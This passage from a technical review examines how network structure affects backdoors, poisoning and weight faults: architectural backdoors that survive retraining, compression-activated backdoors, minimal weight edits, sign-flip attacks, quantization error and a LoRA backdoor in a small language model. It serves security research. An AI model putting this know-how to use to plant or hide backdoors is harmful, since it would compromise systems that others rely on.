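Mingrui He and colleagues also tried the layer x − βf(x), which keeps the skip connection at full strength. On ImageNet, networks with this layer had a clean accuracy of only 17% to 34% and an attack success rate of 75% to 81%. They conclude that the skip connection still delivers the trigger. But their formula for attack success counts every misclassified image, while their description mentions only images assigned to the target class. If they used the formula, a network with 17% to 34% accuracy would score about 66% to 83% without any backdoor, so this test provides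 little evidence about skip connections.

BadRes agrees with the experiments of Yang and colleagues, though not necessarily with their interpretation. In both studies, networks trained with weakened skip connections still learned the backdoor. Testing the claim about residual connections would require training the same network without any skip connections on the same poisoned data, which neither study did. The position of the altered layer also matters, since changing the last layer reduced attack success on ImageNet to below 60%, less than BadNets achieved with the normal architecture.

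*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) cites work by Pang and colleagues in which networks designed by automated architecture search were often more vulnerable to poisoning and backdoors than hand-designed ones. The search tends to produce networks with many skip connections, but these networks are also shallower and wider, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of skip connections either.

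### A defensive layer for deep ResNets

Hassanin, Radwan and colleagues (2020) describe their method in *Mitigating the Impact of Adversarial Attacks in Very Deep Networks* as a defence against data poisoning. But by poisoned data they mean training images with adversarial perturbations, without triggers or changed labels, so they are in effect studying adversarial training.

They trained ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 on images attacked with 10 steps of PGD and found that the deeper networks fitted the data worse. To fix this, they added a Defensive Feature Layer, which passes the output of every convolutional layer through a small deconvolutional block and concatenates the results with the output of the last layer. The blocks are meant to remove the perturbation while keeping details that later layers would lose. With it, the order reversed and ResNet-50 did best.

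The design gives early activations direct routes to the classifier, much as DenseNet does within a block. These routes can carry perturbations as well as useful detail, so any protection depends on what the deconvolutional blocks learn. The routes also carry gradients back to the early layers, which alone could explain why the deeper networks trained better.

The results improved further with a second component, a loss that pulls images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 after adversarial training, with each pixel value changed by up to 0.03.

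| Network | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| With the defensive layer | 90.3% | 64.7% | 57.3% |
| With the layer and the new loss | 91.8% | 74.5% | 61.3% |

The ordinary ResNet-50 did worse with adversarial training than without it, when it scored 21.4% under FGSM. Adversarially trained networks of similar size usually reach around 50% under PGD, so the baseline's training had probably failed. The improvement over this baseline therefore doesn't meaningfully measure the layer's benefit.

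The defended network's scores are also suspiciously high. Even without adversarial training, it scored 38.7% under PGD, an attack that normally reduces such networks' scores to almost zero. As with neural ODEs, the gradients may have pointed the attack in the wrong direction, and Hassanin and colleagues did not check this with gradient-free attacks. Their study is evidence that extra routes can help a deep network fit perturbed images, but not that the layer stops strong attacks or removes backdoors.

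### Trigger strength and feature learning

The experiments above vary the poisoning rate, the trigger and the network together. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (September 2026), Seddik and Seddik worked out how the poisoning rate and the trigger trade off in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The data form two classes, normally distributed around the means μ and −μ. The attacker takes a fraction p of the first class, shifts each point by a trigger with strength α and direction v, and gives it the label of the second class.

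The model computes

f(x) = wᵀx + (β/2)(uᵀx)² + c

and chooses the class by the sign of f. The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. The second squares the input's component along a direction u, which acts as a learned feature.

Suppose first that the model cannot learn features, so β = 0. For a trigger at right angles to the difference between the classes, after allowing for the shape of the noise, the argument is:

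1. The poisoned points tilt the weights w against the trigger by an amount proportional to pα.
2. The trigger moves a test point by α along its direction, so it changes the score by an amount proportional to pα × α = pα².
3. To change the prediction, pα² has to reach a fixed value, so the required strength α is proportional to p^(−1/2).

With feature learning, u aligns with the trigger and β grows in proportion to pα². A triggered point's squared component along u is about α². The score therefore changes in proportion to pα² × α² = pα⁴, so the required strength α is proportional to p^(−1/4).

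If the attacker poisons a hundredth as many points, the trigger must be 100^(1/2) = 10 times as strong without feature learning, but only 100^(1/4) ≈ 3.2 times as strong with it. The table applies the formulas to an example where the clean model is 93% accurate and the attacker wants a success rate of 90%. Trigger strength is in standard deviations of the noise.

| Poison fraction | Without feature learning | With feature learning |
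|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6.0 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 18.8 |

Feature learning makes the attack easier but does not raise its maximum success rate, which is about 98.5% in this example for very small p. In both cases, clean accuracy changes in proportion to p². This change is tiny for small p, so checking accuracy on clean data would not reveal the attack.

In the model, u is assumed to align perfectly with the trigger. When Seddik and Seddik trained u by gradient descent, it reached 60% to 95% of the maximum alignment. The law more favorable to the attacker applies once alignment exceeds roughly p^(1/4) of the maximum, or 10% when p is 0.01%. A random direction in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image typically has an alignment of about 2%, so a feature fixed at random would not help the attacker.

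They checked the scaling on pairs of classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, such as ships and birds, using normally distributed points with the same means and covariance as each pair instead of the images themselves. The fitted exponents were close to −1/2 and −1/4. They also trained a neural network with and without feature learning, and feature learning reduced the required trigger strength at every poison fraction. This is better evidence that the advantage extends beyond the one-neuron model, but it doesn't show that the exponents do.

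The theory is about the training regime rather than the network's topology. The same network can learn features or barely change them, depending on choices such as the scale of its initial weights. The theory's model has no depth, skip connections or parallel branches, so it cannot predict whether VGG or ResNet is easier to poison. But the theory may help explain AlexNet's behaviour. When Abad and colleagues retrained only AlexNet's last layer, the network could not learn new features, and the backdoor hardly worked.

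Seddik and Seddik connect their result to a 2025 finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a language model hardly grows with the size of the training set. The theory explains only part of this finding. If the training set grows a hundredfold and the number of poisoned documents stays the same, the poisoned fraction p falls a hundredfold, and under the theory the trigger must be about 3.2 times as strong. For an unchanged trigger to work with the same number of documents, the required trigger strength would have to depend even less on p.

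### Backdoors built into the wiring

An attacker who supplies the architecture can build in a backdoor without changing the training data. Bober-Irizar and colleagues showed that a fixed path from the input to the output that bypasses the trained layers can stay inactive on ordinary images and disrupt the prediction when a trigger appears. The path has no trainable weights, so training cannot erase it.

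They compared this backdoor with two that are stored in the weights. BadNets plants one by poisoning the training data, and the other method edits the weights directly. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for VGG-11 networks used exactly as the attacker supplied them.

| Backdoor | Clean images | Images with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| BadNets | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Direct weight edits | 77.0% | 19.6% |
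| Architectural | 80.2% | 10.0% |

The architectural backdoor reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, as BadNets did. These results are best cases for the attacker, because the researchers trained 50 networks for each attack and, of those with at least 75% clean accuracy, reported the one that the trigger affected most.

The backdoors differ in how well they survive further training. The researchers took networks trained to recognize German traffic signs and fine-tuned them on Belgian ones. One epoch removed the directly edited backdoor, and BadNets faded gradually, but the architectural backdoor remained. They then reset all the weights and retrained the networks to recognize 12 celebrities, which completely removed the two weight-based backdoors. In the network with the architectural backdoor, the trigger still cut accuracy about eightfold, to roughly the level of guessing, and accuracy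 without the trigger was modestly lower than in an ordinary network.

Childress and colleagues report a similar result from Langford and colleagues. After a complete reset and clean training on ImageNet, an architectural backdoor still succeeded 96.2% of the time, compared with less than 2% for BadNets.

An ordinary skip connection does not have this effect. It also carries a signal unchanged, but trained layers then process that signal, so retraining determines how the network responds to a trigger. Childress and colleagues describe skip connections as benign unless an attacker uses the extra routing to hide something. Bober-Irizar and colleagues also used automated search to look for architectural backdoors built from standard components. The ones they found had little effect on predictions, and fine-tuning removed nearly all of them within a few epochs.

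Their backdoor lets an attacker make the network fail but not choose which wrong class it outputs, because the fixed path treats all classes alike. A direct link from input to output is also visible in the architecture, so a cautious user could reject any network that has one. This rule could exclude harmless designs, such as networks that deliberately feed the original input to later layers.

The 2025 survey groups the ways of detecting architectural backdoors into four families.

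| Method | How it works | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the graph | Compare the delivered network with the intended design | Can miss a backdoor spread over many layers |
| Probing | Search for inputs that abruptly change the output | Expensive, and can miss triggers with several parts |
| Explanation and meta-analysis | Look for unusual attention to one region, or train a classifier to recognize backdoored networks | The backdoor must leave a recognizable trace |
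| Formal verification | Prove that no input near a reference input activates the hidden path | Too slow for large networks |

The survey recommends using several methods together, starting with graph inspection because it takes few resources. The inspection should use the final exported file, since a compromised compiler or export tool can add a hidden path to a network whose source code is clean. Reading the design by eye is unreliable. In a user study by Langford and colleagues, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added component.

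Common defences against poisoned data also work poorly here. Fine-tuning does not change the fixed path. Pruning removes units that stay inactive on clean images, but it may miss a path that shares units with normal processing. Formal verification gives the strongest guarantee, but only for inputs within a small distance of the reference, and a visible patch can easily push an input beyond that distance.

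It is unclear how common architectural backdoors are in practice. Childress and colleagues report that one company's scanner examined 4.47 million model versions on a public repository and flagged 51,700 models for suspicious or unsafe content of all kinds, including some patterns typical of architectural backdoors. At the time of the survey, no public analysis had shown that anyone could trigger the hidden paths in those models.

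## Errors and attacks in the weights

A network's weights can change after training. An attacker with access to the stored file or the computer's memory can alter them, a supplier can distribute harmful updates, and rounding slightly shifts nearly every weight. Altering the weights requires more access than submitting a perturbed input, but it lets an attacker choose which layer to perturb instead of having to start at the first.

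### From a changed weight to the output

In a plain network, changing a layer's weights by E shifts its sums by Eh, where h is the signal it receives. The activation function multiplies each entry of this shift by its slope, which amounts to multiplying by a diagonal matrix D. Each later layer then multiplies the result by its Jacobian. If the change is in layer l of L, the output changes to first order by

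J_L … J_{l+1} D E h.

In a residual network, suppose the change is in the last matrix of a branch, which receives the activations u. If the J's now stand for the Jacobians of the branches, the output changes by

(I + J_L) … (I + J_{l+1}) E u.

The damaged block's skip connection carries a clean copy of the signal past the error, but later skip connections carry the error along with the signal.

The table gives the length of the error at the end of a network of 20 plain layers or 20 residual blocks, in which the signal keeps a length of about 1. A weight change shifts the output of one layer, or of one residual branch, by 10%. Each branch has a gain of 0.1 and an output of length 0.1.

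| Network | Change in layer 1 | Change in layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, gain 0.9 | 0.014 | 0.1 |
| Plain, gain 1.1 | 0.61 | 0.1 |
| Residual, cross terms zero | 0.011 | 0.01 |
| Residual, worst case | 0.061 | 0.01 |

The effect of an early change depends heavily on the gain of the later layers in the plain network, but the position of the change hardly matters in the residual network with no cross terms. The residual errors start ten times smaller only because the branch contributes a tenth of the signal. The residual network would lose that advantage if a fault shifted the branch's output by 0.1 in absolute terms.

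*On the Depth Transfer of Neural Optimizers via L-Smoothness* (2026) bounds the growth of an error in the weights over K blocks by (1 + Cα)ᴷ, where α multiplies each residual branch and C is a constant. Setting α to 1/K keeps the bound below e^C at any depth. By contrast, Soleymani and colleagues showed that in the worst case, an exponentially small change in the first layer of a plain network with batch normalization can clearly change the output.

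### The smallest edit that changes a prediction

Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, asked how small a change to one weight matrix can be and still produce a chosen output. They measure its size by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the entries. For a single input, the answer takes three steps:

1. Choose the new output, for example one in which the top two classes have just swapped places.
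2. Work backward through the later layers to find the shift v that the edited layer's sums need.
3. Find the smallest matrix that turns the layer's input z into v. It is vzᵀ/‖z‖², and its size is ‖v‖/‖z‖.

No smaller matrix works, because a matrix of Frobenius norm s maps z to a vector of length at most s‖z‖. If z = (3, 4) and v = (0.5, 0), the edit has rows (0.06, 0.08) and (0, 0), and its Frobenius norm is 0.5/5 = 0.1.

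In a five-layer network trained on two-dimensional points, the minimum size of an edit that could change the class was 0.421 in the first layer, 0.198 in the second and about 0.105 in the last two. Evans and Tanner also searched for edits by training one layer at a time. Every edit that changed the class was larger than the minimum, though the smallest in the fourth layer was within 6% of it. The pattern across layers was different in a ten-layer linear network, where the edits they found were largest in the first layer, dropped sharply in the second, then grew slowly until the last. Spreading an edit over several layers never raises the total size required, and it reduced the total in the ten-layer network.

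Skip connections leave the formula unchanged. A skip connection before the edited layer is part of the function that produces z, and one after it is part of the function that the second step inverts. For a given input, a skip connection around the edited layer only adds a constant. But skip connections do change the length of v. When the later branches are weak, a shift reaches the output at nearly its original length, so v is about equally long in every block. In a plain 20-layer network with a gain of 0.9 per layer, a shift in the first layer has to be 7.4 times as long as one in the last to have the same effect on the output.

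The second step requires that the later layers can produce the chosen output from some nearby shift. Stacks of residual blocks with branch constants below 1 meet this requirement because they are invertible, but layers with ReLU or pooling may not. With those layers, the method may give an edit that works but is not the smallest.

A backdoor has to change the output for many triggered inputs and preserve it for clean ones, so the edit must be at least as large as the smallest edit that redirects the hardest triggered input alone. The formula extends to a batch of inputs, and the resulting edit has a rank no greater than the number of inputs whose outputs change. Suppose the trigger adds a component of length t to z, at right angles to every clean activation, and the same shift v redirects all the triggered inputs. Then a rank-1 edit of size ‖v‖/t implants the backdoor without affecting clean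 inputs. The edit can be smaller if the earlier layers respond more strongly to the trigger, because t is then larger.

### Backdoors that compression activates

Evans and Tanner applied the theory to networks whose backdoors stay inactive until someone compresses the weights. Earlier attacks of this kind relied on pruning, which sets some weights to zero, or on reducing the weights' precision. Evans and Tanner showed that replacing a weight matrix with one of lower rank can also activate a backdoor. On CIFAR-10, reducing the final layer from rank 10 to rank 8 raised the attack success rate from about 10% to 96.2% in VGG16, 98.4% in ResNet18 and 98.1% in MobileNetV2. Clean accuracy fell by less than 1 percentage point in each network.

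The plain VGG16 and the two networks with skip connections behaved almost identically. This is a weak test of topology, however, because the compression changed the final layer, and there were no later connections to affect the error.

A bound like the one behind certified accuracy applies to changes spread over the whole network. If the correct class leads by m, and the output changes by at most L_θ per unit of weight change, any weight change that alters the prediction must be at least m/(√2 L_θ) in size. For one image and a ResNet18 with a backdoor activated by pruning, m was 2.55 and L_θ about 564, which gives a minimum of 0.0032. Pruning 10% of the weights produced a change smaller than this minimum. The prediction changed only when 17% were pruned, which produced a change more than 20 times the minimum.

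Evans and Tanner describe the 10% level as provably safe for this image under their assumptions. But they estimated L_θ from the Jacobian at the trained weights, and the output could be more sensitive to weight changes elsewhere along the path to the pruned weights. A strict certificate would need a limit that holds along the whole path.

### Flipped signs

Computers store the sign of a number in one bit, so flipping that bit turns 0.8 into −0.8. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025) describes an attack in which someone who can write to memory flips the signs of a few chosen weights. The paper tests two versions of the attack on 48 ImageNet classifiers. The table shows the share of its original accuracy that each network lost after ten flips.

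| Network | Skip connections | Parameters | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | no | 61 million | 88.5% | 50.8% |
| VGG-19 | no | 144 million | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| ResNet-50 | yes | 26 million | 51.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-152 | yes | 60 million | 32.4% | 32.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | yes | 5 million | 95.8% | 99.9% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | yes | 66 million | 25.0% | 27.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | yes | 89 million | 28.4% | 60.8% |
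| ViT-B/16 | yes | 86 million | 99.8% | 99.6% |

AlexNet's accuracy fell from 56.5% to 6.5%, a relative loss of 88.5%. ConvNeXt-Base still classified about 60% of images correctly after the first version of the attack.

Topology does not explain the spread in results. The two plain networks did badly under the first version, but so did EfficientNet-B0 and ViT-B/16, which have skip connections. ConvNeXt-Base also has skip connections and is nearly the same size as ViT-B/16, but it lost 28% of its accuracy, while ViT-B/16 lost almost all of its accuracy.

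In five families of networks, Galil and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and vulnerability either. EfficientNet-B7 held up far better than the small B0, but B6, the second largest of the eight EfficientNets tested, lost 97%. The results for B6 and B7 in the paper's first version look like estimates, because every value is a multiple of 0.5, unlike those of the other networks. The second version gives similar losses for both.

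The distribution of sensitivity among the weights may better explain the ranking. In many networks, flipping the signs of up to 100,000 random weights did not consistently reduce accuracy, so only a few weights can be critical. Protecting about 1% of the weights against a different bit-flip attack reduced ResNet-50's average accuracy loss from 93.9% to 1.3%, although MobileNetV2 still lost 44.3%. These results support the idea that a few critical weights make networks vulnerable, but showing that differences in their number or importance explain the ranking would require measuring them in every network.

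The ranking is unstable. EfficientNet-B4 lost 9.4% of its accuracy after nine flips and 97.8% after ten. ResNet-50 looks moderately robust under one version of the attack but is among the most vulnerable under the other. A small loss of accuracy may therefore mean only that the attack missed the critical weights.

In ShuffleNetV2, flips in early layers did far more damage than flips in late ones. Galil and colleagues suggest that errors compound as they pass through the later layers. Early convolutional filters also process more positions in the image, and every later feature depends on them. Evans and Tanner found that later layers were more sensitive in Phi-2, a language model, but they looked for the smallest edit that changes the answer to particular inputs. Such an edit is not necessarily the most damaging one across a whole test set.

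### Rounding and quantization

Quantization stores weights with fewer bits, which saves memory but rounds each weight. Song, Ranjan and Li (2021), in *Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness*, split the resulting error in a layer's sums into three parts. If the input x arrives with an error Δx, and rounding changes W by ΔW, the total error is

WΔx + ΔWx + ΔWΔx.

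The first part is the inherited error, the second is the new error, and the third is usually small enough to ignore. Every layer passes on the errors it receives and adds its own. Song and colleagues call the resulting growth the quantization error amplification effect, after the similar effect that Liao and colleagues found for attacked images.

If the new errors in different layers are unrelated, their mean squares add up. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) models random bit flips with a gain of λ and a new mean squared error of ν in each layer. The accumulated mean squared error levels off at ν/(1 − λ²) if λ is below 1, grows in proportion to depth if λ is 1, and grows exponentially with depth if λ is above 1.

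*Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) proves an upper bound on the final error of a residual network. To compute it, multiply the new error from each block by (1 + K) for every later block, where K is the Lipschitz constant of that later block's quantized branch, then add the results. With 50 blocks, K = 0.05 and a new error of length ε in each block, the bound is 209ε. If the skip connections carried unrelated errors forward unchanged, the sum of those errors would typically have length 7ε.

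Baek (2026), in *Numerical Fragility in Transformers*, examined the rounding that occurs during computation, a study first posted in 2025. If the largest gain ρ of a residual branch is below 1, the ratio of the block's largest gain to its smallest is at most

(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ).

This ratio, the condition number, limits how much an error can grow relative to the signal in a linear layer. It is at most 1.11 for ρ = 0.05 and at most 19 for ρ = 0.9. A plain layer's condition number has no upper limit, because the layer can erase most of the signal and preserve the error. Residual connections therefore weaken the build-up of rounding error relative to the signal, but they do not shrink the error itself.

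Trained transformers may not meet the condition. Fernando and Guitchounts's measurements imply a mean squared branch gain of about 13 in Llama's early layers. Baek's formula for the total error does not need ρ to be below 1. It estimates the error each layer adds and multiplies it by (1 + ρ) for every later block. In all 18 runs on GPT-2, the estimates correlated positively with the actual error, and including the later blocks improved the prediction in 17. The method was worse at identifying the layers responsible, with an average rank correlation of 0.36.

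Measurements in larger language models suggest that training slows the growth of errors. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) compared quantized and original versions of Qwen3, OLMo3, Gemma3 and OLMoE models. The error added by each block tended to point against the error carried over from earlier blocks, so the two partly cancelled. Comparisons with randomly initialized models showed that the slow growth comes largely from pretraining, not just from the small size of the rounding errors.

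This is a negative cross term, and even a weak one can stop the error from growing. Suppose a block receives an error of length 1 and adds an error of length 0.3. If the two are at right angles, their sum has length 1.04. If the cosine of the angle between them is −0.15, the length stays at 1.

Singh (2026), in *RDQ*, reports that the KL divergence between a quantized and an original LLaMA-3-8B grows faster than linearly with depth. This is compatible with an error that grows only linearly, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in the output scores. Singh also found that the variance of the residual stream grows 6,548-fold across the network, so typical activations become about 81 times as large. An early rounding error that kept its original size would end up about 81 times smaller relative to the signal.

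Robustness to input perturbations does not guarantee robustness to weight errors, and adversarial training can make rounding the weights more harmful. Song, Fallon and Li (2020) found in *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks* that adversarially trained networks lose more accuracy under quantization than ordinary ones. In the 2021 study, storing every weight of an adversarially trained network in three bits lowered its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.3% to 19.8%. Giving selected layers more bits restored it to 83.7%.

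The evidence on skip connections is mixed. In *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations* (2025), ResNet-18 tolerated clearly more computational noise on CIFAR-10 than VGG-11 did, and the researchers consider skip connections the likely reason. The two networks also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of skip connections. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) cites work by Ji and colleagues in which removing skip connections kept activations easier to quantize, but with a different trade-off between training and accuracy. Skip connections may limit the growth of rounding errors while making activations harder to quantize.

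### Removing a backdoor from part of an adapter

Developers often customize a language model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and adds the product of two narrow matrices to each weight matrix. The resulting adapter is a small, easily shared file that can contain a backdoor. The adapters in *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (Fu and Gao, 2026) had rank 8 and made the model output a harmful command when a trigger phrase appeared.

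The defence measures how the trigger changes the output of each adapted layer, then removes the main direction of that change from the adapter's weights. It lowered the attack success rate from 60.4% to 0% when applied to all layers of a 500-million-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Fu and Gao then limited the total size of the weight change and applied it to different parts of the network.

| Layers treated | Attack success |
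|---|---|
| None | 60.4% |
| Early (0–7) | 70.8% |
| Middle (8–15) | 66.7% |
| Late (16–23) | 12.5% |
| All, with the same limit | 19.6% |

Treating only the early or middle layers made the attack more successful, but it also raised the rate of harmful output without a trigger from 8.3% to 66.7%. After early treatment, the model was nearly as likely to give this output on a clean prompt as on a triggered one. The backdoor had become less selective, which is different from the trigger becoming more powerful.

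Fu and Gao suggest that the change disrupts general representations in the early layers, so the model falls back on the memorized command. The order of the layers fits this explanation, because an early edit alters the input to every later layer but leaves those layers' part of the backdoor in place. A late edit disturbs less of the network and acts on the backdoor's contribution shortly before the output. However, the comparison covers one small model, and the clean-prompt rates correspond to 1 and 8 prompts out of 12.

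Even the complete treatment suppressed the backdoor without erasing it. After one round of training on five poisoned examples, attack success returned to 100%, while the original model, without the adapter, was still at 0%. After a second round, the original model reached 100% too.

### Whether parallel paths dilute an error

Averaging K branches divides an error in one of them by K, but residual networks and transformers add their branches without dividing by K, so the sum contains the whole error.

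Merging paths by addition probably also increases the share of neurons affected by errors, according to *Automated design of error-resilient and hardware-efficient deep neural networks* (2019). If errors independently affect 10% of the activations on each of two paths, 19% of the sums contain an error. Concatenation would keep the share at 10%, at least until the next layer mixed the two paths.

When a network splits into parallel paths, a fault before the split reaches all of them. GoogLeNet, whose modules have four branches, lost 98.8% of its accuracy when the first version of Galil and colleagues' attack flipped the signs of ten weights.

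Two sign flips, each in a different expert, reduced the accuracy of the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B on 50 mathematics problems from 78% to 0%. Experts are parallel subnetworks, and the model sends each token through only a few of them, which should protect it better. In a related test, the damaged expert processed only about 4% of the tokens, but the answer was gibberish from the first word. The expert had processed part of the prompt, and Galil and colleagues think attention carried the corrupted activations to tokens that never passed through that expert.
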